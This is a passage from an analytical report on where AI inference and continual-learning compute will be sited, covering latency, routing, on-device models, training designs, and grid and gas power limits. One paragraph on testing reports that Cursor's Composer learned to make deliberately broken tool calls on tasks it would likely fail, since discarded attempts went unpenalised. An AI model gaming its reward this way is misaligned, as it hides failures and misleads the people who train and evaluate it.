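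Stored context also ties a conversation to the site that handled its earlier turns. A request sent elsewhere arrives without its context, and Google Cloud warns that the new chips must then reprocess the entire input. For a 100,000-token input to K3, this takes at least 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 10 seconds of one GPU's time at 40% of peak speed. Doing this once takes little compute, but a coding agent may run for hundreds of turns. Snap, which makes Snapchat, told Google Cloud that routing requests to chips that already hold their context let it reuse stored work on up to 75 to 80% of lookups.

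A session's context can also move to another site. Sending the 3.1 GB for a 100,000-token K3 session would take a quarter of a second at 100 Gbps, so a router should normally keep a session at one site and move it only if that site fails or fills up.

### How much distance delays an answer

At 5 microseconds per km of fiber, a site 2,000 km away adds 10 milliseconds in each direction, or 20 milliseconds per round trip. Real cables don't run straight and network equipment adds some delay, but the total is usually still tens of milliseconds. The user waits for it mainly before the first token, because the tokens after that arrive in a steady stream whose speed doesn't depend on distance. By vLLM's figures, K3 generates between two and seven tokens in 20 milliseconds.

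Queues can delay a response more than distance does. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) timed Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on Amazon's cloud from seven regions, with more than 900,000 measurements. The typical request got its first token soonest from a nearby datacenter. But the slowest 5% of requests from London, Virginia and Oregon would have been quicker on another continent. In London, delays rose during the day while connection times stayed stable, so the likely cause was a shortage of free chips. A company may therefore give its users faster answers by building more capacity 2,000 km away than by adding a few racks in a crowded city.

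Agents are even less sensitive to distance. Suppose an agent works for an hour and makes 200 calls to tools 2,000 km from the model. The round trips add 4 seconds, or 0.1% of the hour. Even at 10,000 km, they would add only 20 seconds.

The uses that do need a nearby site involve quick exchanges with people or machines. In conversation, people usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so 20 milliseconds of network delay is acceptable for a voice assistant, but 100 would be noticeable. Code suggestions that appear as someone types have a similarly tight limit. A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per correction, so its fast controls have to run on board. For voice and typing, a few sites on each continent are enough, and they can be any size.

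### Routing requests between sites

Since copies of a model don't depend on each other, an operator can send each request wherever chips are free. Lorica cites a demonstration in which Google routed requests across American and European clusters with less than 1% routing overhead. That figure covers choosing a destination but not the time the signal takes to cross the Atlantic. Google Cloud's router chooses a cluster based partly on how full its stored-context memory is, and redirects traffic automatically when a cluster or region has problems.

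There are few independent results at scale. Bernhard and Katla (2026), in *Solyx AI Grid*, tested their own router on real GPUs in three American datacenters, and it updated its routing information in 0.2 milliseconds. But the two experiments used only six and nine GPUs, so they are weak evidence of how the router would handle a surge at a site with 37,000.

The links that carry users' requests don't need much capacity. If every GPU at a 100 MW site handled 2,633 tokens per second, as in LMSYS's test, the text would come to about 3 Gbps at 4 bytes per token. Images and video would add to this, but a medium site would still need far less capacity than the dedicated fiber for long-distance pretraining provides.

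Routing helps with uneven demand. Daytime in America is night in much of Asia, so a company with customers in both can use the same chips for longer each day. One campus can do this just as well as 40 small sites if the extra delay is acceptable. Chips left idle at night can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

Redundancy is a better reason to have several sites. A company that needs 1 GW for inference and wants to survive the loss of any one site has to build a spare site. With a single 1 GW campus, the spare doubles the capacity it has to build. With 250 MW sites the spare adds 25%, with 100 MW sites 10%, and with 25 MW sites 2.5%. Most of the reduction in spare capacity therefore comes from going from one site to about ten. A company that can interrupt its training for a few hours may not need a dedicated spare, because it can switch its training chips to inference.

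### Data-location laws

Laws about where companies may keep data can force them to build in particular countries. Russia requires companies to store its citizens' personal data inside the country. China has a similar rule for operators of critical infrastructure and for companies that handle the personal data of very large numbers of people. The European Union's looser data protection law allows transfers abroad if the destination has adequate protection or the companies accept certain contractual safeguards. Some governments and banks go further than the law and require domestic processing in their contracts.

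Data-location laws affect how many countries need a site, but they don't limit the size of each site. A small country with strict laws might get one or two medium sites because its users don't need more. The European Union could fill a gigawatt campus and still keep all the processing within its borders. These laws therefore increase the number of medium sites more than they increase those sites' share of the world's compute.

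### Why large campuses will still serve users

The arithmetic so far shows no disadvantage to a large site. A 1 GW campus can run 5,100 one-rack copies of K3 as easily as 40 sites of 25 MW can run 130 each. If a company already has a campus with idle chips, it will use them before it builds anything else.

Training campuses are likely to have older chips available for inference, because companies move their largest training runs to newer hardware every year or two. Hyperstack ran K3, with its full million-token context, on 32 H100s, which rent for $64 an hour in total. This was a single test by a company that rents out GPUs, and it doesn't show that H100s are a cheap way to serve K3. But at 32 chips per copy, a site with 100,000 H100s could run about 3,100 copies of K3, a model released years after the chips.

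Companies rarely disclose which chips do which job, so it is uncertain how much of this reuse happens. If inference grows much faster than training, as JLL expects, last year's training chips won't be enough. Companies will then have to build new sites mainly for inference, and it is the size of these sites that is undecided.

So far, companies have offered their largest models from fewer places than their small ones. Martin and Dogar found Claude Opus 4.1 in only three of Amazon's cloud regions, while the smaller Haiku was much more widespread. They attribute this to the scarcity of the newest chips. The difference is weak evidence about site size, because a cloud region can contain many separate buildings. But it shows that users haven't needed a frontier model close by.

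### Inference on phones and personal computers

The campus forecast assumes that inference moves onto users' own devices. Current models are much too big for that. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory and a typical laptop has 16 to 32 GB, and other running programs need some of it. K3's weights alone would fill about 100 phones. A million tokens of its stored context takes another 27 GB, so a phone couldn't hold even the context from one very long agent session.

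Smaller models are catching up on some tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token. The model beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is older than GPT-6, on a banking benchmark and one of them on a test of tool use, but trailed well behind on expert-level science. Even this model needs about 190 GB at 4 bits per weight. A phone that can spare 8 GB has room for about 16 billion parameters at that precision, so the same ability would have to fit in a model 23 times smaller.

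Speed is the other obstacle. A device has only one user, so it can't spread each read of the weights across thousands of requests. With 23 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, it has to read about 11.5 GB for every token. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second would generate about nine tokens per second, even if the model fitted in its memory. Expensive desktop computers with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory can do much better, but few people own one.

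Devices will probably take over many light tasks, such as dictation, short summaries and searching a user's own files, where privacy and working offline are advantages. These tasks could make up a large share of requests but only a small share of compute. Suppose 80% of requests use 1,000 tokens each and the other 20% are agent tasks that use 100,000 each. Moving all the short requests onto devices would remove less than 4% of the tokens, and an even smaller share of the compute if those requests were already using smaller models.

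A future phone may well run a model as good as today's frontier models. Whether inference then moves out of datacenters depends on whether people are satisfied with that model. As long as they give their hardest and longest tasks to the best model available, most inference compute will stay in datacenters, and both medium sites and gigawatt campuses will probably compete for it.

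## Estimating the effect of continual learning

A model that learns on the job gathers experience during ordinary inference, which can happen at a site of any size. Turning that experience into a better model and sharing the result may require a large site, depending on where the learning takes place.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, defines one learning update as a function of three things: the model's weights, any state stored outside the weights (such as notes), and new experience. The update can change the weights, the stored state or both. Companies could build this in three main ways:

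- Every site sends its experience to one place, where a trainer updates a single model for everyone.
- Each user or firm gets its own memory, or a small set of added weights, and the shared model stays as it is.
- Copies at different sites learn separately, and the company merges their changes from time to time.

### The traffic from 100,000 working models

Suppose 100,000 instances of a model each generate 50 tokens per second. At 2,000 requests per rack, they need about 50 racks, or 10 MW. Together they generate 5 million tokens per second, which at 4 bytes per token is 160 Mbps, or about 1.7 terabytes of text a day.

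Sites also have to receive updated weights. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is a terabyte, and sending it to a site once a day takes an average of 93 Mbps, which is slower than some home internet connections.

Averaging gradients at every step would take 20,000 times as much bandwidth as sending the text. A trillion 16-bit gradient values come to 2 terabytes, and sending them every five seconds takes 3.2 Tbps.

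| Design | What crosses the network | Average traffic | Site size needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central retraining | Text to the trainer, a new model back each day | 160 Mbps out, 93 Mbps back | Any size to run the model; the trainer may need more |
| Memory or added weights for each user | A user's own files, if the user switches sites | Close to zero | Any size |
| Separate learners, merged daily | Each site's model out, the merged model back | 93 Mbps each way | Any size with a few racks to spare for training |
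| Gradients averaged every five seconds | One number for every weight | 3.2 Tbps | One campus, or sites with dedicated fiber |

The 160 Mbps covers only what the models write. Coding agents that read four times as much as they write would raise it to 800 Mbps. If the trainer also needed a record of which experts handled each written token, that would add almost a kilobyte per token, or about 38 Gbps. The total would still fit on a 100 Gbps line.

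Network bandwidth therefore doesn't determine whether to use central retraining or merging. For a site with more than about 58,000 instances, sending the weights takes less bandwidth than sending the text, but neither takes much.

### Retraining in one place

Central retraining is the only one of the three designs for which a company has published results from live weight updates at scale. Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

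0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Deploying a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These two changes almost cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

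Cursor then applied the same approach to Composer, its much more capable coding agent. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for regressions and, if it passes, deploys it.

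Each cycle takes about five hours. In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and it is unclear how many cycles produced them. Live training only supplements Composer's main training, which uses simulated sessions.

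Distance would hardly slow this five-hour cycle. Sending a terabyte at 100 Gbps takes 80 seconds, less than half a percent of that time. Cursor also expects agents to work for longer before a user checks the results, which would make feedback rarer and leave more time for transfers.

The trainer could be small too. Suppose a cycle uses 5 billion tokens and the model, like Composer 2, has 32 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, training takes about 10²¹ operations. Two GB200 racks running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could finish in about an hour.

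Learning from everything the models write would take much more compute. For the 100,000 instances above, running a model like Kimi K3 with 104 billion active parameters, the trainer would need about 1,560 GPUs, or 22 racks. That is 0.43 MW of training for every megawatt of inference. The trainer would reach 1 GW once the company had about 2.3 GW of inference, or 23 GW if it trained on only a tenth of the text. A central trainer could therefore justify a gigawatt campus, but only if the company runs a very large amount of inference and trains on a large share of the text it produces.

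Cognition describes its training as close to continual learning. Gayton quotes its head of research, "we're always training", although the company still releases the results as separate models. SWE-1.7 came out on 8 July 2026 and SWE-2 on 10 September, about nine weeks later. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks, and SWE-2 explores less. But Cognition attributes SWE-2's gains to better training methods and three times as many practice environments. Cognition's account is much weaker evidence than Cursor's experiments because the company hasn't published how often it updates its models or a measured gain from live use.

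### A memory for each user

A company can also let each agent learn by keeping a memory, without changing the model's weights. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that do this by writing down skills, revising them after feedback and retrieving them when a similar task comes up.

Agents can learn surprisingly well from stored feedback. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent recorded corrections and whether its attempts had succeeded. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Results also improved with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed, or about a quarter, which is easier to interpret than a ratio like 2.6 because ratios can look large when the baseline is low.

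Written memories take up so little space that they have no effect on site size. If each user's memories take up a megabyte, a million users need one terabyte of storage, and moving one user's memories to another site takes a fraction of a second.

Adapters, the small sets of added weights used in some reinforcement learning, are larger but still manageable. If each of 2,000 users on a rack had a 100 MB adapter, the adapters would take up 200 GB of the rack's roughly 14 TB of memory. Reading them would add about 2% to the memory traffic for K3 requests with 100,000 tokens of context. The users would still share the main model, so the company would keep nearly all the savings from batching.

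Retraining all the weights for one customer, by contrast, requires a separate copy of the model for that customer. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe a service from Applied Compute that lets customers do this with K3, and say it puts extraordinary stress on their training, communication and storage systems. A copy of K3 needs at least 16 GPUs, or about 44 kW of site capacity, so a 25 MW site has room for hundreds of copies. A large bank could easily afford its own copy, but an individual user could not.

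*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes a form of continual learning that suits medium sites particularly well. While the user is away, such as overnight, an agent reviews its recent work, corrects its mistakes and trains the lessons into its weights. The chips that serve users by day could do this at night. However, the paper describes today's agents as "largely static" between sessions, so this is not yet common practice. A global company might prefer to use those chips at night to serve customers in other time zones.

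Companies may combine memory and training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to use its stored experience better. A company could then retrain one shared model centrally every few hours or weeks and keep each user's notes in the datacenters that handle that user's requests. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations.

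### Merging separate learners

Merging is the design that would help medium sites most, because it spreads the trainer across all of them, and no site would have to host one for the whole company. At the ratio calculated above, a 100 MW site could use about 30 MW to learn from everything its other 70 MW produced.

A medium site would produce plenty of data for continual learning. The 100,000 instances in the example generate 5 billion tokens in 17 minutes, and a full 100 MW site could hold several times as many instances. Cursor found that live feedback is noisy and that training on it takes large batches to show progress, but a site this size could collect those batches on its own.

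The difficulty is combining what the sites have learned. The simplest method is to average their weights, as DiLoCo does. DiLoCo's learners tend to learn similar things because they train on shares of one dataset, but sites learning from different users might not. If one site in a hundred learns something useful by moving a weight from 1.00 to 0.90 and the others leave it alone, the average is 0.999, so averaging removes 99% of the change. If two sites learn opposite habits, the averaged model may have neither.

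User feedback makes this worse. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message from a user can call for several changes, each applying only to certain tasks, and that some messages aren't a reliable basis for any lasting change. For instance, "stop adding comments" may be right for one team's code and wrong for another's. A central trainer with the original conversation can try to learn when the correction applies, but averaged weights don't contain that conversation.

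A better way to merge is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. According to Cognition, Moonshot trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each combination of subject area and effort level, then combined these specialists with "multi-teacher on-policy distillation". The combined model attempts tasks itself and is corrected using the specialists' predictions. Moonshot's success with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model is the strongest evidence that merging can work at the frontier.

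Moonshot's distillation of specialists is still some way from merging models that keep learning from users. Moonshot planned its specialists in advance, so it knew which one to consult for each task. If a hundred sites had each learned from a different mix of users, someone would first have to find out what each site's model was good at. Distillation also requires its own training run, which needs a trainer somewhere. Cognition avoided this extra stage for SWE-2 by training all effort levels in a single run.

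Testing is another obstacle. Cursor's model Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those attempts instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor found and fixed both problems in one model with one training system. If models at 40 sites learned separately, the company would have to test all 40 every few hours, because each could develop different bad behaviors.

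No company appears to have published a system that merges separate models after each has learned from live users. A forecast that depends on this design should allow for a substantial chance that the design never works well enough to use.

### Why campuses may still win

In the traffic example, a company can send experience and weights between sites cheaply. This could favor medium sites, but it also lets the company run its models at medium sites and do all the learning on a gigawatt campus.

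Cursor's recent history is evidence for large campuses. Cursor, which had built the fastest published learning loop, said it was "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced that it would train on SpaceX's Colossus infrastructure. It then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute, and cited Colossus 2's million H100-equivalents as a reason to expect a major improvement. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) told customers that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs.

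Data from deployment was also sent to the large models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering how developers work and interact with agents. Even 10 trillion tokens of text are only 40 terabytes, which take less than an hour to send at 100 Gbps. Models trained this way do learn from deployment, but through occasional large training runs on pooled data.

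Frequent runs of this kind would increase the demand for campuses. A company that does one 100-day pretraining run a year can use its training campus for other work almost three quarters of the time. With a new base model every quarter, pretraining would keep the campus busy all year. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the model has a new, larger base model and had a longer reinforcement learning run than Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026. It scored 46.3% on the company's own coding benchmark, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6. This gain can't be compared directly with those from Composer's live updates, but it helps explain why a company with a working five-hour loop still wants bigger training runs.

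Data-location laws and contracts favor local learning, because they can stop a company from sending conversations to a central trainer. Sending weights instead of text doesn't fully solve this, because models can memorize passages from their training data. Customers bound by such rules will probably get local memories, adapters or dedicated copies of the model. That keeps some learning local, but the racks could be in a medium site or in one hall of a gigawatt campus in the same country.

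## Checking how much power a site can get

Most AI work could run at medium sites, and nearly all of it could also run on a gigawatt campus. The choice may therefore depend on where a company can get electricity, and on whether the grid has the spare capacity that the medium-site forecast relies on.

### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as very hot afternoons. Much of this equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 grid regions that serve 95% of the country's peak demand and found that average demand was 53% of the peak.

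The researchers, who are at Duke University, then estimated how much new demand these regions could serve if the new customers cut back when the grid was under strain:

1. They took each region's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter values as the most it could serve in those seasons.
2. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour.
3. In any hour when the total went over the limit, they cut the new demand by the excess.
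4. They raised the new demand until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would have used by running at full power all year.

Suppose a region can serve 100 GW and companies build 5 GW of datacenters there. The datacenters can run at full power when everyone else uses 94 GW, but have to drop to 2 GW when everyone else uses 98 GW.

| Share of energy cut | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
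| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Epoch AI says the 76 GW estimate requires datacenters to throttle their chips for 22 hours a year. That is 0.25% of the year's 8,760 hours, so it expresses the cuts as equivalent hours of full shutdown. Datacenters would actually reduce their power use during about 85 hours a year, and would keep at least half their power in 73 of those.

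By cutting back its power use when asked, a datacenter would lose the equivalent of only 66 hours of work over three years, so getting power even a month earlier would more than make up for the cuts. That gives datacenters a financial reason to cut back, which slides on the National Academies' website suggest they may lack. This incentive disappears once the site has its connection, so the utility would need a binding contract or direct control over the site's power. The site could also keep its chips running on batteries or generators during the cuts.

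More seriously, the study ignores transmission. Norris and colleagues warn that a region can have enough power plants while lines in one part of it are overloaded, so their results aren't an accurate estimate of how much new demand the grid can serve. The study also ignores limits on how quickly power plants can start up or change their output.

In other ways the estimate may be too low. It leaves out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond what they need for the expected peak. Canary Media reports that the utility Duke Energy plans for a 22% reserve, while datacenters seem to peak at about 80% of the power they could draw. A utility might therefore build 122 MW of generation for a 100 MW datacenter that never uses more than about 80 MW.

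The regional figures matter more for site size than the national total. With cuts of 0.25%, PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, could serve another 13.3 GW. Its neighbour MISO could serve another 11.6 GW, and Texas another 6.5 GW. No other region has more than 8 GW to spare, and six have less than 1 GW. A 10 GW campus would use most of the spare capacity even in PJM. A 1 GW campus would fit within the total for most regions, but the lines at a particular site might not be able to carry the load.

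New datacenters could use up this 76 GW of spare capacity in about three years if they all relied on it and companies kept building at the 2026 pace. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel estimates that companies are adding about 20 GW of IT capacity in the United States in 2026, or roughly 25 GW with overheads. This supports Dwarkesh Patel and Dean's doubt that spare capacity can sustain the medium-site forecast beyond 2028.

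Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about the total and thinks enough batteries and rarely used power plants could free up 20% of the grid, or about 200 GW. In the Duke estimates, that much new demand would require cuts of nearly 5%, spread over about 1,800 hours a year. It would be hard to cover so many hours with batteries alone, so companies would also need a lot of backup generation.

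### Gas plants with power to spare

For its 23-site design, Epoch AI listed large gas plants with spare capacity. It estimated each plant's spare capacity by subtracting its average output in 2024 from its maximum output. The plants each have 307 to 779 MW to spare, for a total of 10 GW. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produced only about 2% of what it could have produced by running constantly for a year.

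The median plant on the list has 384 MW to spare, which is enough for a large site. None has enough for a gigawatt campus, even combined with its neighbours. Two plants in Georgia, a few hundred metres apart by their coordinates, have 846 MW to spare between them, and two in New Jersey, about 1 km apart, have 895 MW. Epoch AI considered only plants above 300 MW, so the list doesn't show how many medium sites might fit beside smaller plants.

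A plant that runs only 2% of the year probably runs when the region needs it most. A datacenter next door would have to cut back at those times or use backup power. Running the plant all year would also take much more gas and might require a new air permit. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply so much power, and treats them as a sign of how much power is available nearby.

A few places may have more. Epoch AI cites John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, who said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". His statement contradicts Patel and Dean's premise that no single place has 1 GW to spare, but is consistent with their view about 10 GW.

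### When the local lines are full

Even a small datacenter can overload the equipment that serves a neighbourhood. In *Integrating Data Centers at the Edge*, Garg, Long and colleagues simulated a power line in the San Francisco area with a peak demand of about 11 MW and a transformer that could handle about 16 MW. They added a 10 MW datacenter and a 1 MW one, running at 60% and 80% of capacity. Peak demand rose to 16.5 MW, slightly more than the transformer could handle. The overload would have been larger with the datacenters at full power.

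The researchers then tested ways to avoid replacing the transformer. Dimming lights and adjusting thermostats in nearby buildings reduced the peak by only 0.2 MW. Also heating those buildings with the datacenters' waste heat reduced the peak by an average of 17% across the cases studied, which would be enough to keep the existing transformer. But this assumes the buildings use electric heating and can take the waste heat when the line is busiest.

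A 100 MW site would need its own substation on a high-voltage line instead of a connection to a neighbourhood line like this one. The San Francisco result therefore applies mainly to sites below 20 MW.

A Houston study is more relevant to the 25 MW sites that AI companies have been seeking. Energy Exemplar's *How AI Data Centers Change Siting, Interconnection, and Capital Risk* models six possible connection points for a datacenter of that size. In the model, the lines had plenty of spare capacity at night but almost none at 2 or 3 p.m. in mid-July. This is only moderate evidence, because Energy Exemplar sells the software it used and reports its results without megawatt figures.

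If the lines are full only on summer afternoons, a battery could power the site during those hours. Running a 25 MW site for four hours takes 100 MWh of storage. The utility can also add capacity. EnergyCapitalHTX reports that CenterPoint, Houston's utility, expects to connect 8 GW of new datacenters in the area by 2029.

Small sites still have an advantage, because more places can supply 25 MW than 1 GW. But a company that wants 1 GW from 25 MW sites has to find 40 of them and check the power lines at each one.

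### How long a connection takes

Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. It says that larger requests take longer but gives no average for smaller ones. Norris and colleagues found that some utilities have reported waits of seven to ten years. Part of the delay comes from equipment. Buyers waited two to five years for a transformer in 2024, up from less than a year in 2020.

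A small site avoids most of this delay only if a nearby substation has spare capacity. If it needs a new transformer, it joins the same queue as other projects. Garg and colleagues say even modest new loads can lead to upgrades that take several years.

A large site can also shorten the wait by agreeing to cut its grid use at certain times. Camus, a grid software company, tested this with Princeton University and the modelling firm encoord, using hypothetical 500 MW datacenters at six candidate sites in one PJM utility's area (Camus 2025). Unlike the Duke study, theirs included the transmission lines. Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* reports that flexibility shortened the wait by up to five years.

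That result weakens the case for medium sites, because a 500 MW site can sometimes get power quickly too. The effect on cost is smaller. According to Utility Dive, a conventional connection adds $764 million in supply costs for each gigawatt of datacenters, and making a fifth of the service conditional saves $78 million of that, or about 10%.

Google, which would benefit from faster connections, sponsored the study, according to Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane*. Only a handful of utilities and grid operators have set up the technical systems and rules for flexible connections, according to Canary Media.

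### Rules that treat small sites as large

Utilities worry that they will build expensive equipment for a datacenter that closes early or never opens, leaving other customers to pay for it. Many therefore have special terms for large customers, such as long contracts, minimum bills and deposits. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) describes a database of 65 such tariffs and service rules in 33 states.

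Utilities often classify a 25 MW site as large. Lorica cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis in which half of 55 utility tariffs set the threshold at 25 MW or less. Utility Dive reports that thresholds ranged from under 1 MW to 150 MW among the tariffs the laboratory's researchers examined in 2026. Some tariffs add up all of a customer's sites, so a company with forty 25 MW sites in one utility's area could face the same terms as one with a 1 GW campus.

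Federal rules are also taking shape. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered PJM to justify its rules within 60 days or suggest changes. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) provisionally defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that:

- is at a single site and has a peak demand of at least 50 MW;
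- connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts;
- does not share a grid connection with a power plant, an arrangement that FERC is handling separately.

FERC wants clearer procedures for connecting these customers, agreements that make them pay for the upgrades they need, and new services for those willing to limit their use of the grid. Other regional grid operators got similar orders, according to White & Case. The Energy Department had proposed a 20 MW threshold, so FERC's version is less strict for small sites.

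In October 2026 FERC approved a PJM rule that limits splitting a project to stay below the threshold. Lorica reports that the rule combines related facilities within a mile of each other if their total demand reaches 50 MW, so a company can't avoid the large-load rules by dividing a 100 MW project into four neighbouring buildings with separate connections. It can still build four 25 MW sites in different towns, though local tariffs may treat each one as a large customer.

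Large-load rules reduce the advantage of small sites but don't make them a bad choice. A well-funded AI company that expects to use all its power can accept a long contract and a minimum bill. A small developer may find it harder to provide deposits and guarantees.

### The queue in Texas

In Texas, requests for power far exceed what the grid can deliver. Seyfarth Shaw (2026) reports that as of late July 2026, large customers had asked to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for datacenters. The state's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation*. Energy Exemplar says that in June only about 9 GW of the requests had approval to start drawing power.

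Many requests are speculative or duplicates, so the grid operator, ERCOT, has a new process for large loads meant to identify the credible ones. By late July, about 205 GW was preliminarily eligible for the first round, Batch Zero. The size threshold is 75 MW, so the process covers the 100 MW sites in Patel and Dean's first forecast but not 25 MW sites.

Governor Greg Abbott then halted new state environmental and construction permits for datacenters until ERCOT and the state's utility commission finish a review, EnergyCapitalHTX reports. The governor-elect has also pledged to pause approvals, according to Lorica. A small site may avoid ERCOT's new process but still face a freeze on permits.

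### Lines for several gigawatts

A site that needs more than a few gigawatts can exceed the capacity of transmission lines. The highest-capacity American routes, with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 10 GW campus that relied on distant power plants would need at least two of these routes, plus spare capacity in case one failed. China, India and the European Union have built direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW, but the United States would have to build such lines first.

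Very large sites also make it difficult to balance supply and demand on the grid. A KPMG energy specialist told Energy Exemplar that a sudden 1.2 GW outage at a South Texas nuclear plant in 2024 put significant stress on the grid. A campus that suddenly disconnects causes the opposite problem, leaving the grid with too much power. Epoch AI notes that a large GPU cluster's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts even in normal operation.

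### Generating power on site

Companies can also build their own power plants, mainly to avoid the difficulty of connecting to the grid, according to Troutman (2026). Dylan Patel expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to use on-site power, although it almost always costs more than grid power.

Combined-cycle gas turbines are the most efficient option because they use the turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity. They cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, but only three companies make them, and buyers face long waits. Dylan Patel says Google is paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, has said the wait for one turbine's blades extends beyond 2030.

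Smaller generating equipment is easier to find. Dylan Patel counts more than 16 makers of gas-powered equipment such as adapted jet engines, ship engines, large piston engines and fuel cells. He thinks developers can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt. At that price, generators for a 1 GW campus would cost $3.5 billion, which is $2 billion more than combined-cycle turbines. The extra $2 billion is about 8% of the cost of the campus's buildings and racks, which is about $24 billion in Epoch AI's estimates.

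Anthropic's purchase falls within this range. Lorica cites a report that the company is spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of gas generators, or $2,000 per kilowatt. Anthropic hasn't disclosed where the generators will go, so the purchase doesn't show that it plans a gigawatt campus. They could power one campus, several large sites or seventeen 100 MW sites.

An off-grid site can't use all of its generating capacity, because it has to control its voltage and be able to restart after a blackout without the grid. In Texas, this can reduce a site's usable capacity by 20 to 40%, according to KPMG's specialist. If that range applied to Anthropic's generators, they could support about 1.0 to 1.4 GW of datacenters off the grid, at $2,500 to $3,300 per usable kilowatt.

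Spare generators add proportionally less to the cost of a large campus. A site that must keep running when one generator fails needs a spare. With 50 MW turbines, a 100 MW site needs three instead of two, or 50% extra, while a 1 GW campus needs 21 instead of 20, or 5% extra. The smaller site can lower its extra capacity to 10% by using 10 MW engines, since it would then need 11 instead of 10.

Gas supply can limit very large campuses that generate their own power. At 40% efficiency, a 1 GW plant burns gas at a rate of 2.5 GW, or about 200 million cubic feet a day. A 10 GW campus would need about 2 billion cubic feet a day, as much as a large interstate pipeline carries. At the time of its analysis, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacenter with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, partly because of the pipelines such a site would require.

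Generators also need air permits. Dylan Patel considers these manageable and suggested that developers could avoid much of the red tape by building in Texas. That advice looks weaker now that the state has frozen new environmental permits for datacenters. Lorica reports that SpaceXAI faces two unresolved lawsuits, one over turbines it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration.

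### Combining the grid with on-site power

SpaceXAI's first Colossus site started with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. It now uses grid power when demand is low and its own generators at peak times, according to Epoch AI. This provides the kind of flexibility that the Duke estimate assumes without having to stop the chips.

New rules in PJM will make this combination easier. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes new kinds of transmission service for datacenters that share a connection with a power plant. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) explains that under one, a customer reserves a fixed amount of guaranteed grid power for at least a year. Another provides grid power without a guarantee, and a third provides temporary service until the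 utility finishes its upgrades.

For example, a 1 GW campus with 700 MW of its own usable generation could reserve only 300 MW from the grid, which would otherwise support only a site on the border between medium and large. If many campuses do this, a forecaster can't infer a site's maximum size from the spare grid capacity nearby.

### Which sizes each kind of power favors

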